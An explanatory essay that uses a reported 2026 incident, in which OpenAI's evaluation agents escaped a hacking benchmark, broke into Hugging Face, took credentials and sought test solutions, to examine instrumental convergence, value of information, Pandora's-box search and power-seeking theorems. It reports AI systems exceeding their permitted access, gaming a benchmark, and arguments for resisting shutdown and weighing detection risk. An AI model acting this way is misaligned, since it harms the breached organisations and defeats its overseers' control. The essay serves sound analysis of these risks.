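# Why an AI agent might seek out organisations that hold model weights or security knowledge

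## What the claim says and where it came from

An AI agent is an AI model that takes many steps towards an assigned task, using tools such as a browser or a command line. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials (passwords and keys) that its services use. The company could not name the attacker or the model behind the agent. Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was its own. OpenAI had been measuring how well several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could break into computers, and had made them less likely to refuse such work for this test. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke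 into Hugging Face's production database, looking for solutions to the test.

Even before OpenAI came forward, The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, called the attack an ironic twist because an AI agent had broken into a platform for AI. The victim, Hugging Face, hosts many of the world's freely available models, and OpenAI wrote that its agents had inferred that the company might hold models, datasets and solutions relevant to the test. One could generalise from this that a capable agent left to itself will seek out places that hold models and knowledge. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, had arguments for expecting such behaviour long before any agent was capable of it.

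### From a chess robot to a general thesis

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One was the drive to acquire resources. In a March 2008 talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he called a system intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever the goal is and however engineers built the system. He said that a robot that was intelligent in this sense, and had no goal except winning at chess, would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

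Omohundro (2013) discussed information in a later piece, *Rational agents have universal drives*. He wrote that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and that systems would be motivated to acquire information "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors". This is close to the idea that the Hugging Face breach revived, but Omohundro was listing ways to acquire information and did not say whom an agent would spy on.

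The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the terms now used for this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For the robot, winning at chess is a final goal and getting a faster computer is an instrumental one. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that the same instrumental goals are useful for many different final goals, so an observer could predict some of an agent's behaviour while knowing almost nothing about its final goals. He expected agents to value many kinds of information for this reason, but not all information. An agent that can call on reliable expert advice may have little need to know things itself, acquiring knowledge takes time and effort, and a fact that will never change any of the agent's decisions is no use to it. Bostrom also disliked the word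 "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, whereas filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies that we would not normally call a drive.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that Bostrom's wording conflates two claims. The first is that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and the second is that a wide range of agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. So even if a copy of a strong model would be useful to almost any agent, it takes a separate argument to show that agents will try to get one.

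The word "instrumental" can also mislead. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, had said that the models developed no agenda of their own. In *Going rogue*, written soon after the breach, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom agreed that they kept the objective OpenAI had set, but replied that the danger lies exactly there, in a given objective pursued with relentless competence. He may well be right about the danger, but that leaves open what sort of instrumental goal took the agents to Hugging Face. The convergence thesis is about things that are useful for many different purposes. A stockpile of software flaws would fit that description, but the answer to one test question would not, because it is useful only for that question.

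### Three predictions about the same agent

The claim that an agent will seek out whoever holds the most can mean three things, which differ in what the agent would look for, what it would pass over and when it would stop. In one case, OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark, which is a standard set of tasks for measuring what AI models can do. The programmer Simon Willison traces it to a paper of May 2026. Alderson reproduces the instructions in *The first known runaway AI agent*. The agent gets a program to analyse and a server to attack, and it has to take control of the server and copy a secret value from it into a file as proof. A program called the scorer decides whether the agent has passed.

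In a specific search, the agent looks for something its current task needs in the place most likely to hold it. An agent stuck on an ExploitGym task would look for a worked solution or the scorer's code, and Hugging Face would matter only as a likely place for benchmark files. The agent would ignore customers' files, the answers to other tests and the weights of thousands of models. It would stop searching there once it had the item or good reason to think the item was elsewhere. If the solution were on a graduate student's web page, the agent would go there instead. Alderson interprets the breach as a specific search, in which the agent looked for datasets and correctly inferred that Hugging Face hosts many of them. He sees benchmark cheating as part of a more general habit of checking whether someone has already answered the question, a habit developers otherwise want.

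In a general search, the agent looks for the place that holds the most useful information overall, rather than for a particular item. It would prefer large and varied collections, spend its time on indexes, internal documentation and search tools, and pass over a small source even if that source held the one file that would finish the task. It stops when it expects the benefit of another hour of reading to be worth less than the time and resources used, so the stopping point depends heavily on its budget. A simple test for general search, at least in principle, is to change the task and see whether the agent's destination changes. An agent that needs a court judgment and is searching for that item should go to the court's website. If it goes to the model hub again, general search starts to look like the better description.

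Capability-seeking means acquiring model weights, security knowledge, computing power or access because they let the agent do more later, whatever its goal. The evidence for it would be that the agent takes things that don't help with the task, such as credentials for systems it has no present reason to enter or copies of models it does not run. It might or might not also take the benchmark's solutions. The activity would have no obvious end, even after the agent passed the test, because more capability is nearly always of some use. The agent would have reason to stop only when the effort or the risk of detection outweighed the gain.

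The same act can fit more than one of these descriptions. Hugging Face found that the intruder had harvested credentials for its cloud systems, which sounds like capability-seeking. OpenAI says the agents used stolen credentials to get the test solutions, which would make the theft a step in a specific search. To decide between these readings, we would need to know whether the agents kept credentials they had no reason to keep for the test.

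The fact that the agent stopped is also hard to interpret. Scott Alexander wrote in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the agent got everything it wanted and went back to its exam, which is how a search for something specific should end. But OpenAI credits Hugging Face's security team and software with detecting and stopping the activity. If the defenders ended the intrusion, we can learn little from how it ended about what would have been enough for the agent.

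Alexander had earlier made his own division in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*. He argued that training an AI to succeed at tasks gives it goals at several levels: to succeed at the current task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain capabilities that make it more successful in general. The first corresponds to specific search and the third to capability-seeking. The second is a rival explanation to general search, since an agent might visit a large model hub merely because such visits helped it succeed in training. Alexander's example of such a habit is GPT-5.1, which silently used a calculator to add one and one on about 5% of unrelated queries, apparently because training had somehow reinforced calculator use.

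If investigators have the model's reasoning trace, also called its chain of thought, they can read what the model wrote to itself while working. A mention of a missing file before the agent starts looking is evidence of a specific search. Remarks about what might be useful later would point to capability-seeking.

### What weights and security knowledge allow

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's permission and alter it by further training. Hugging Face benefited from being able to run a model itself when it responded to the breach. It first sent its records of the attack to commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, from the Chinese laboratory Z.ai, on its own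 machines. GLM-5.2 is an open-weights model, meaning that it is "available for anyone to download and use" (*AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge*, 2026).

An agent that has copied a model's weights still needs hardware to run them on. The memory needed is roughly the number of weights times the bytes per weight, so a model with a trillion weights at one byte each needs about a terabyte just to hold the weights. Readers who commented on Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed about what hardware such an analysis requires. One worried that it would take a server with eight Nvidia B300 processors, and another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four Sparks, which are small desktop computers also made by Nvidia.

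An agent's own weights are a separate matter from another model's. When an agent runs on GPT-5.6 Sol, the weights stay on the developer's machines, and the agent's tools send text to the model and act on the text that comes back. Today, Omohundro's self-copying robot would be an agent that copies its own weights off those machines and runs them elsewhere. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI systems have already broken in and broken out, but that full escape is still hypothetical. Hugging Face was a poor place to look for the agent's own weights, because OpenAI keeps those of GPT-5.6 Sol private and described the stronger model as a research prototype for internal use only.

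Security knowledge is information about flaws in software, ways to exploit them, and credentials that open systems. Much of its value depends on secrecy. Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* describes a zero-day as a flaw that an attacker can exploit without the software's owner knowing. A zero-day loses much of its value once the owner learns of it and users install a fix. Credentials can lose their value even faster. Hugging Face, for example, revoked the affected ones and began replacing others as a precaution. Copied weights keep their value longer because nobody can recall them.

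### Who holds them

Four kinds of organisation come up in this connection, and they differ as much in what they give away as in what they own.

| Kind of organisation | Open to anyone | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub (Hugging Face) | Most of the weights and datasets it hosts | Private repositories, customers' access tokens, internal datasets |
| AI laboratory (OpenAI) | Research papers, the weights of some models | Weights of its strongest models, training code, large computing clusters |
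| Vulnerability database (the US National Vulnerability Database) | Descriptions of known flaws | Little, since unpublished flaws mostly sit with software makers and the people who found them |
| Security firm (CrowdStrike, which is advising OpenAI on the breach) | Warnings and some tools | Clients' records and network details, results of security tests |

An agent that wanted strong model weights and computing power would do best to look in an AI laboratory. OpenAI's agents started inside one and left, which suggests they wanted something else, but this is weak evidence if they couldn't reach the weights there. An agent that wanted known software flaws could read about them in a public database without breaking into anything. For unknown flaws, it would have to try software makers or security firms, or find the flaws itself. An agent that can find them itself, as OpenAI's agents did along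 the way, has less need for other people's lists.

The hub is the hardest case to interpret, because an agent might go there either on a general search, drawn by its breadth, or to look for the files of one benchmark. It is also exposed. Alderson notes that Hugging Face has more interfaces running untrusted models and code than he can count. Attackers who are not AI agents have reason to be interested in it too. In *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*, about an earlier intrusion, TechRadar remarked that those who want to compromise AI models often target the company.

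Most of what a hub holds, though, is free to download. An agent with internet access that wanted GLM-5.2 could download it, as Hugging Face itself did, and would gain nothing by stealing it. Wanting weights therefore does not by itself explain a break-in there. It might do so if the agent wanted a private model or one whose owner approves each download, or if it meant to tamper with models that other people use. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, but it did find that the intruder had reached internal datasets and credentials, which the public site does not offer. In a passage quoted by the journalist Mathew Ingram, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding how the scorer worked.

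## How an agent would choose where to look for information

An agent that needs information usually has several places to look, and must decide where to start and how much effort to make. Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, gives a way to calculate this for an ideal agent. Such an agent assigns a probability to everything that bears on its choice, and updates those probabilities correctly when it learns something. It picks the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the act's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. No AI model is ideal in this sense, but the calculation shows what an agent would have to want and believe for visiting a large model hub to make sense.

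### What a source is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts:

*value of information = E over signals [max over acts of expected utility given the signal] − [max over acts of expected utility now]*

A signal is anything the source might report, and E is a probability-weighted average. For each possible signal, the agent works out which act would then be best and how well that act would do. It averages these results over the signals and subtracts the result it would expect from choosing straight away.

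Suppose an agent has two methods for finishing a task. One earns 100 and the other earns nothing, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. If it picks now, its expected earnings are 50. A source that always identifies the right method would raise them to 100, so it is worth 50. A source that is right 80% of the time would raise them to 80, so it is worth 30. A store of a million files is worth 0 for this decision if none of them would change which method the agent picks. This illustrates Bostrom's point about useless facts.

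More sources do not always help either. Once the agent has heard from one 80% source, a second, independent source of the same quality is worth nothing. If the two agree, the agent does what it already planned to do. If they disagree, the odds are even again, and the agent loses nothing by following the first source. A source's value also depends on the agent's other options. If a third method earns 90 for certain, the perfect source is worth only 10, and the 80% source is worth nothing because the agent would take the sure 90 whatever it heard.

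So the size of a store is a poor guide to its value, unless the larger store contains everything in the smaller one and is no harder to search. Anyone who says that an agent will go to whoever holds the most is in effect assuming that both conditions hold.

The engineer Ronald Howard developed this way of valuing information in a 1966 paper, which Howard and Matheson (1984) reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*. He was reacting to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's information theory outside communications. Shannon's theory measures the information in an event by its probability alone. Howard complained that, on this measure, a whale steak for supper and the loss of all your assets in the stock market would carry the same information if they were equally probable.

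Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract without knowing its own costs, which could be anything from 0 to 1, or its rivals' lowest bid, which could be anything from 0 to 2. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs before bidding would add 1/96 to that, while learning the lowest rival bid would add 27/96. The range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of costs, but learning the rival bid is worth 27 times as much because the company can then control whether it wins. Howard joked that he had demonstrated the "payoff in industrial espionage". By the same reasoning, an agent taking a test might gain far more from learning how it is scored than from learning more about the task.

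In Howard's example, knowing both numbers is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values. The pair of 80% sources was worth less than the sum of its separate values. An agent therefore can't value a large collection by adding up the values of its files. But it can set an upper limit, because no real source is worth more than perfect knowledge. In the case of the two methods, a break-in whose drawbacks for the agent exceed 50 cannot be worthwhile, however much the victim holds. People have begun to build this kind of reasoning into AI agents. *Value of Information* (2026) uses Howard's measure to decide when an agent should interrupt its user with a question.

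### When looking is free

An ideal agent never expects to lose by gathering information if doing so uses no time, money or other resources. The statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, in answer to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to a correctly calculated one based on less. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

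The proof starts with the act that looks best before the agent learns anything. The expected utility of that act now is the average of its expected utilities after each possible signal. After any signal, the agent can still choose that act, or switch to a better one if there is one, so its best choice is at least as good as the original act. The same is therefore true on average over all signals. The gain is zero only if a single act would be best whatever the signal. This result holds only in expectation, and someone who follows a wrong racing tip can still lose money they would otherwise have kept.

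Good's result gives only weak support to the idea that agents will gather information whatever their goals. It shows that free information is never worth less than nothing, but the information may still be worth nothing. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" excludes all costs, including time and the chance to do something else. Almost no search by an AI agent is free in that sense, since every step uses computing time.

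Philosophers have also found cases in which even free information does harm. In one of Ahmed and Salow's examples, a clock has no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. Someone who glances at it can tell the direction only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, they know only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and two of those are even. So a person who looks before betting on odd or even will always favour the wrong one, and would do better not to look. Good's proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the possible observations never overlap. Here, a glance when the hand is at 53 leaves 52, 53 and 54 possible, which overlaps with the 51, 52 and 53 left possible when it is at 52. The example relies on a contested view of what a glance tells you.

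Risk aversion can have a similar effect. Many people prefer a sure million to a gamble with a higher average payout and a 1% chance of nothing, yet choose the riskier prize when both options will probably pay nothing. Good's proof rules out this combination of preferences, though some decision theorists think it reasonable. Ahmed and Salow show that people with these preferences will sometimes want to turn down free news about the draw, because the news could lead them to a choice they now reject.

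Two cases from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz are closer to an AI agent's situation. In one, from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader can find out who the villain is before deciding whether to read a crime novel. Looking takes no effort, but it spoils the book. An agent that wanted to solve a problem by itself would be in the same position if someone offered it the solution.

In the other case, a reliable predictor has filled two boxes according to whether she expected you to look out of the window at the weather before choosing one. If she expected you to look, she put $1 in the black box. If she expected you not to, she put $2 in the white one. You think both equally likely. Without looking, you take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If you look, then whatever the weather, you become confident that she expected it and take the black box, which by your original estimate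 is worth only 50 cents. Schwarz assumes causal decision theory, on which an agent counts only what its own act would bring about. Something similar could happen in a safety test if the evaluators had arranged the files differently for agents they expected to snoop.

### When looking costs something

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman solved the problem of where to search when every place charges a fee. He imagines Pandora in front of several closed boxes, each containing a prize of unknown size. For each box, she knows the odds of each possible prize and the fee to open it. She can open the boxes in any order and stop whenever she likes, and she keeps the best prize she has found. She also has a fallback, which may be worth nothing, that she can take if no prize is better.

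In principle her best move could depend on every combination of boxes she might open later. Weitzman proved that it does not. She can give each box a single number, its reservation value z, using only that box's own cost and odds:

*cost = E[max(X − z, 0)]*

X is the unknown prize. Suppose Pandora already holds a sure prize worth z. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box would improve on that prize, counting zero when the box turns out worse. This average equals the cost of opening the box, so she does not care whether she opens it. Weitzman's rule is to open the closed box with the highest z, and to stop once the best prize found so far is higher than the z of every box still closed.

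The rule can recommend surprising choices. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) gives a simplified version of Weitzman's own example. Box A costs 15 to open and holds 55 or 100 with equal chances. Box B costs 20 and holds 240 with a chance of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. Box A is cheaper, safer and better on average, but its z is 70 and that of box B is 140, so Pandora should open B first. She then expects 78 overall, against 75 if she starts with A, because she can still open A if B is empty. Only a prize big enough to end the search is a reason to open a box now, so the bad outcomes do not affect the order. An agent that follows the rule will often try unlikely but valuable targets early, so an observer cannot conclude from this behaviour that it has strange goals.

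### One task or many

An agent might need one particular file, worth 100 to it. When a box holds either a prize R, with probability p, or nothing, z is R − cost/p, provided the expected prize exceeds the cost. Since every place might hold the same file, the agent should start where the chance of success per unit of cost is highest. Weitzman notes that this is also the standard way to look for a lost object. The numbers below are invented, but they put the places in a plausible order.

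| Place | Chance that it holds the file | Cost of searching | Reservation value z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project's public pages | 0.3 | 1 | about 96.7 |
| A large hub | 0.2 | 10 | 50 |
| A laboratory's private store | 0.02 | 40 | −38 |

The agent starts with the public pages. If the file is there, it stops, because the file's value of 100 exceeds the hub's z of 50. If not, it tries the hub. If the file isn't there either, the agent gives up without opening the private store, where the search cost of 40 exceeds the expected prize of 2. (When z is negative, it equals the expected prize minus the cost, here −38.) The laboratory may own far more than the other two places combined, but that doesn't matter to an agent that wants one file.

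In this example the agent ends up at the hub 70% of the time, although it would rather have found the file elsewhere. An investigator would need to know where the agent had looked before to tell from the visit what kind of search it was making. If the agent already had its own solution worth 60 to fall back on, it would still check the public pages but would not visit the hub.

The values in the cost column depend partly on the agent's skill. If the value for breaking into the hub were only 0.5, the hub's z would be 97.5, and the agent would go there before it read the public pages. A more capable agent can therefore behave more aggressively than a weaker one with the same goal, just because it finds difficult places easier to get into.

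The private store can become the best place to look first if its contents have many uses, as model weights or a collection of unpublished software flaws could. Suppose the contents would help with N tasks, each worth 100, while the other two places could still help with only one. The chance of success stays at 0.02 and the cost at 40. For 20 or more tasks, the store's z is 100N − 2,000. At 20 tasks z is zero, so the agent has no reason either to open the store or to avoid it. At 21 tasks z is 100, which is higher than the z of the hub or the public pages.

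The exact threshold depends on the example's assumptions. If each of the N tasks had its own public pages and its own files on the hub, the agent could expect to gain 36 per task by searching for each separately. Trying the store first would then be better than never trying it only if there were at least 32 tasks. Either way, a place that holds a lot of information is worth a search that takes a lot of effort only if the agent has many uses for what it finds.

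The agent may count future uses of the information, even if it doesn't yet know what they are. One task today plus a one-in-ten chance of 250 later ones gives an expected number of tasks, N, of 26, which is enough for the agent to search the store first. This gives the agent a reason to seek capabilities only if it cares about the later tasks. If its goal ends with the present assignment, N is 1, however useful the store might be to someone else.

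The uses can also be spread over a group. If 30 agents have one task each and share what they find, as OpenAI's agents did with some of their finds, the group has an N of 30. This makes a break-in harder to interpret, because a large N does not necessarily mean large ambitions. A complete answer key to a benchmark would help with every task in it, so a team working through the benchmark could reasonably put great effort into getting the key without wanting anything beyond the test.

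### How far the model applies

Unlike Pandora, who knows the odds, an AI agent has to guess them. For a single task, the guess hardly matters for the private store. Even if the agent thought the file had an even chance of being there, the store's z would be only 20, still below the hub's. With many tasks, the guess matters a lot. Raising the estimated chance from 0.02 to 0.04 would cut the number of tasks needed to put the store first from 21 to 11. An agent that overestimates what famous organisations are hiding will therefore break into them too readily.

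An agent may also learn the odds as it searches. *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that a rule based on reservation prices remains optimal for many ways of learning during the search. Real models may not search this way. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) found that a small model could follow the optimal policy in a version of Pandora's problem when given the probabilities, but that agents in more realistic tasks did not search optimally.

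The assumption that the boxes are independent is harder to defend. Pandora learns nothing about one box by opening another, but web pages link to each other, and a project's public pages may include the missing file's location. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour boxes whose contents are closely related to those of others, but he doubted that any simple rule would capture this. He seems to have been right about the difficulty, since according to Beyhaghi and Cai, no efficient method comes even close to the best plan in some versions of the problem with related boxes. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (Gergatsouli and Tzamos, 2023) adapts the rule by recalculating every reservation value after each opening, which gives reasonably good results when the aim is to keep total costs down.

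The original rule misses the value of sources such as indexes. Suppose the agent can consult a catalogue, at a cost of 1, to find out whether the hub has the file. The catalogue contains no prize, so its z is −1 and Pandora would never open it. Without it, the agent spends 10 for a 0.2 chance of 100, an expected gain of 10. With it, the agent spends the 10 only when the file is there, which raises the expected gain to 18, or 17 after the cost of the catalogue. So an agent that wants a single file may still have good reason to go first to indexes, internal documentation and search tools. This makes such behaviour considerably weaker evidence of general search.

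Credentials raise a related difficulty. A stolen password has no value in itself to an agent that only wants a file, but the agent may need it to open the box that holds the file. Beyhaghi and Cai describe work on problems where the searcher can open some boxes only after opening others. In the simplest cases, ranking boxes by an adjusted reservation value still gives the best order, because the adjusted value accounts for the boxes that each one gives access to.

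Weitzman's Pandora problem also assumes that the searcher opens one box at a time. A team of agents can search several places at once, in which case the order of their visits reveals less about their preferences. Weitzman expected a searcher with limited time to shift from long shots towards safer boxes.

An agent also has to account for the risk of detection. Weitzman notes in a footnote that one term in his equations can represent the chance of an accident that wipes out the rewards and ends the search, and getting caught would have much the same effect. If each attempt on the hub carries a 10% risk of detection, the hub's z falls from 50 to about 28.6. The same risk at the private store raises the number of tasks needed to rank it first from 21 to 29.

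How much detection matters to an agent depends on its goal. An agent that only wants to pass a test loses nothing if someone discovers the break-in after the result is final. An agent with hundreds of future tasks could lose the chance to do any of them, unless it can keep using what it took, as it might with copied weights. So the agents with the most to gain from a valuable target may also have the most reason to be careful about attacking it.

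Finally, Pandora cares only about prizes and fees, but an agent might object to breaking in, as Thorstad does to robbing banks. One could represent the objection as an addition to the fee. If the agent counts the harm to the hub's owners as more than 10, the hub's z turns negative and the agent stays out. But a large enough prize can outweigh any fee. An agent that counts the harm of breaking into the private store as 1,000 will still break in once it has more than 520 tasks that the contents would serve. If the agent's goal instead rules out breaking in altogether, the store is not among its boxes, however many such tasks it has.

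## Whether almost any goal favours gathering information and resources

A source is worth more effort to an agent that has more uses for its contents. If the instrumental convergence thesis is right, almost any capable agent can use more resources and information, so large stores of model weights or security knowledge would attract nearly every kind of agent.

### The argument, premise by premise

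In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pairs the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. If the orthogonality thesis is true, an observer can't infer a system's final goals from how capable it is.

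Getting from a goal to a search for resources takes five premises, and people who make the argument often leave the last two unstated:

1. The agent has a final goal that its later actions can still affect.
2. More resources or information would make success likelier or greater.
3. The agent recognises this.
4. The benefit exceeds the cost of getting them, including time and the risk of failure.
5. Nothing in the agent's goals rules out the means.

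With his chess robot, Omohundro goes through these steps quickly, from a harmless goal to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

Model weights could help an agent pursue almost any goal in two ways. With its own weights and enough hardware, an agent could run more copies of itself, which could work in parallel and continue if someone switched one off. Omohundro notes that losing one copy matters less when there are many, but he expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it is surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. With the weights of a stronger model, an agent could give that model the parts of its task that it does badly itself. But if copies have reason to doubt each other's commitment, an agent has much more reason to doubt a model that someone else trained for another purpose.

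Security knowledge is useful only for the access it gives, but that access can be broad, including computers to run on, accounts with money in them and private files. An agent may also have reason to get this knowledge early. Omohundro expects systems to prefer acquiring resources sooner, because they can then use the resources for longer and stop others from getting them first. Similar reasoning applies to knowledge of a software flaw, since the owner might fix the flaw next week.

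So the second premise looks plausible for both assets. The others depend heavily on the goal. Bostrom derives self-preservation only for an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Improving its own mind or hoarding resources first would be irrational, because you would have to wait longer for the milk. Once you have the milk, the agent has no use for resources.

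A goal can also be bounded but not yet achieved. Suppose an agent cares only about passing one test and already has a 99% chance of passing. Stealing information could raise that chance by at most one percentage point, so a break-in with a 2% chance of disqualifying the agent would be a mistake even if what it stole guaranteed the right answer. An agent with a 10% chance of passing could gain up to 90 percentage points, so it has far more reason to take the risk.

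Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face only small drawbacks of this kind. He replies that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. That seems right for a drawback such as a dislike of deceiving people. It is less convincing for delay and the risk of failure, which skill reduces for a wide range of goals. But skill also makes the honest route easier, so it is hard to say in general whether more skill shifts the comparison towards or away from that route.

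The fifth premise fails for anyone whose other values the means would violate, as in Thorstad's bank example. It also fails for an agent that has a rule against unauthorised access among its goals, rather than only in its instructions.

### One outcome against three

A small example makes some of this exact. Suppose an agent must choose a path at a fork and cannot turn back. The narrow path leads only to outcome A, while the wide path lets it choose between outcomes B, C and D. We don't know the agent's goal, so we treat the value it places on each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution.

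The agent takes the wide path whenever its favourite outcome is B, C or D. Whatever the shape of the distribution, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the favourite, so the wide path is best with probability 3/4. With n outcomes on the wide path, the probability is n/(n + 1), which is 90% for nine outcomes and 99% for ninety-nine.

This is a small example of instrumental convergence. If obtaining weights or credentials is like taking the wide path, most agents will want them, though they will use them for different things. The table shows what happens to the 3/4 when the details change. It assumes every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, which matters for the rows with costs and thresholds.

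| Change to the example | Chance that the agent takes the wide path |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| B, C and D are one outcome under three names | 50% |
| Chance, not the agent, picks between B, C and D | 50% |
| The wide path costs 0.1 | 65% |
| The wide path costs 0.25 | 50% |
| The wide path costs 0.5 | 27% |
| The agent's goal rules out B | 67% |
| The agent's goal rules out B and C | 50% |
| The agent's goal rules out the wide path itself | 0% |
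| All outcomes above 0.1 are equally good, all others equally bad, and the wide path costs a trifle | 10% |

If taking the wide path carries a penalty c between 0 and 1, the chance that the agent takes it is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. A penalty of about a quarter of the difference in value between the worst and best possible outcomes therefore removes the tendency. Adding outcomes to the wide path raises the chance, but never above 1 − c. If the penalty is 0.5, an agent with random values is more likely to take the narrow path even when the wide one leads to a million outcomes.

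The last row describes an agent that is easy to satisfy. Nine times out of ten, outcome A is good enough, so the agent has no reason to give up even a little for a choice between three others. If only outcomes above 0.5 were good enough, it would take the wide path 44% of the time.

A ban matters most when it covers the path itself. If we think there is a chance q that the agent's goal includes such a ban, the wide path gets 3/4 × (1 − q), and the narrow path is the better bet only if q is more than one-third.

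The argument depends mostly on the assumption that each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. That makes sense if we know nothing about the agent, but someone who has set an agent a test usually has a fair idea of what it is after. If A is "pass the test with the materials provided" and there is a 97% chance that A is the favourite, then there is only a 3% chance that the wide path is best. But if the agent can't pass with those materials, A becomes "fail the test", and the wide path looks attractive again.

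### What the general theorem proves

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that move the agent between them, possibly with some randomness. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

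Their definition of "most" makes no assumption about which goals are likely. For any reward function, they rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many arrangements favour each action. At the fork, if the four outcomes have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 arrangements. The wide path is best in the 18 that don't give A the reward of 4.

The theorem compares a narrow action and a wide one, both available at the same point. It applies if everything the agent could do after the narrow action matches something it could do after the wide one once the states are relabelled, and if the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them. Then, for any reward function, at least as many arrangements of its rewards among the states favour the wide action as favour the narrow one. If the wide action also offers an extra option that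 is sometimes the best one, then for some reward functions strictly more arrangements favour the wide action.

This holds for every discount rate, but it is sometimes a weak result. In the paper's main illustration, an agent can go left, go right or enter a state it can never leave, and going right leads to more options than going left. Yet when rewards are independent and identically distributed, an agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to go left or right, because the extra options only appear later.

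Turner and colleagues have a version of this result that applies to many more environments, for agents that care about average reward over an unlimited future. Given two similar sets of states they could stay in, such agents tend to end up in the larger one. They therefore tend to avoid shutdown, which leaves them only one state to stay in. In *Pac-Man*, a player caught by a ghost is stuck in a "game over" state, while a player that survives can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's real score.

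The paper also gives a measure of power:

*power of a state = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V − R]*

V is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect starting from that state, R is the reward for being in that state, and E is an average over reward functions. Subtracting R removes what the agent gets without doing anything, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If rewards are independent and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice between two such states has a power of 2/3 when the agent is patient.

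Optimal agents do not always tend to seek power in this sense, though it may sound like a tautology that they do. Turner and colleagues construct a case in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the action that leads to less power is the better one with probability 2/3. A simple search example gives the same numbers. A big store gives access to three outcomes, while a nearby page gives access to two of the same three and is slightly quicker to reach. An agent goes to the store only if its favourite outcome is the one the page lacks, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise it goes to the page, because it can get its favourite outcome there sooner.

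The results apply most cleanly when choosing one option rules out others. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible, but an agent can often look for information without giving up other options. For example, it can read a project's public pages and still go to a model hub afterwards. Turner and colleagues also prove that when an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, the states differ in power by at most 1 − γ times the range of possible rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, that is 0.01. A patient agent therefore gains almost no power by being at the hub rather than one reversible step away. Breaking in is different because the agent can't undo the attempt, which may alert the defenders.

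The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how to use every option. An appendix describes a state with an astronomical number of actions, only two of which lead to places the agent can't otherwise reach, each to a different one. An optimal agent benefits from being in that state. A real agent would almost certainly never find those two actions, and might have more usable power in a state with fewer theoretical options. Similarly, a hub with millions of files gives an agent only the options it can find and run.

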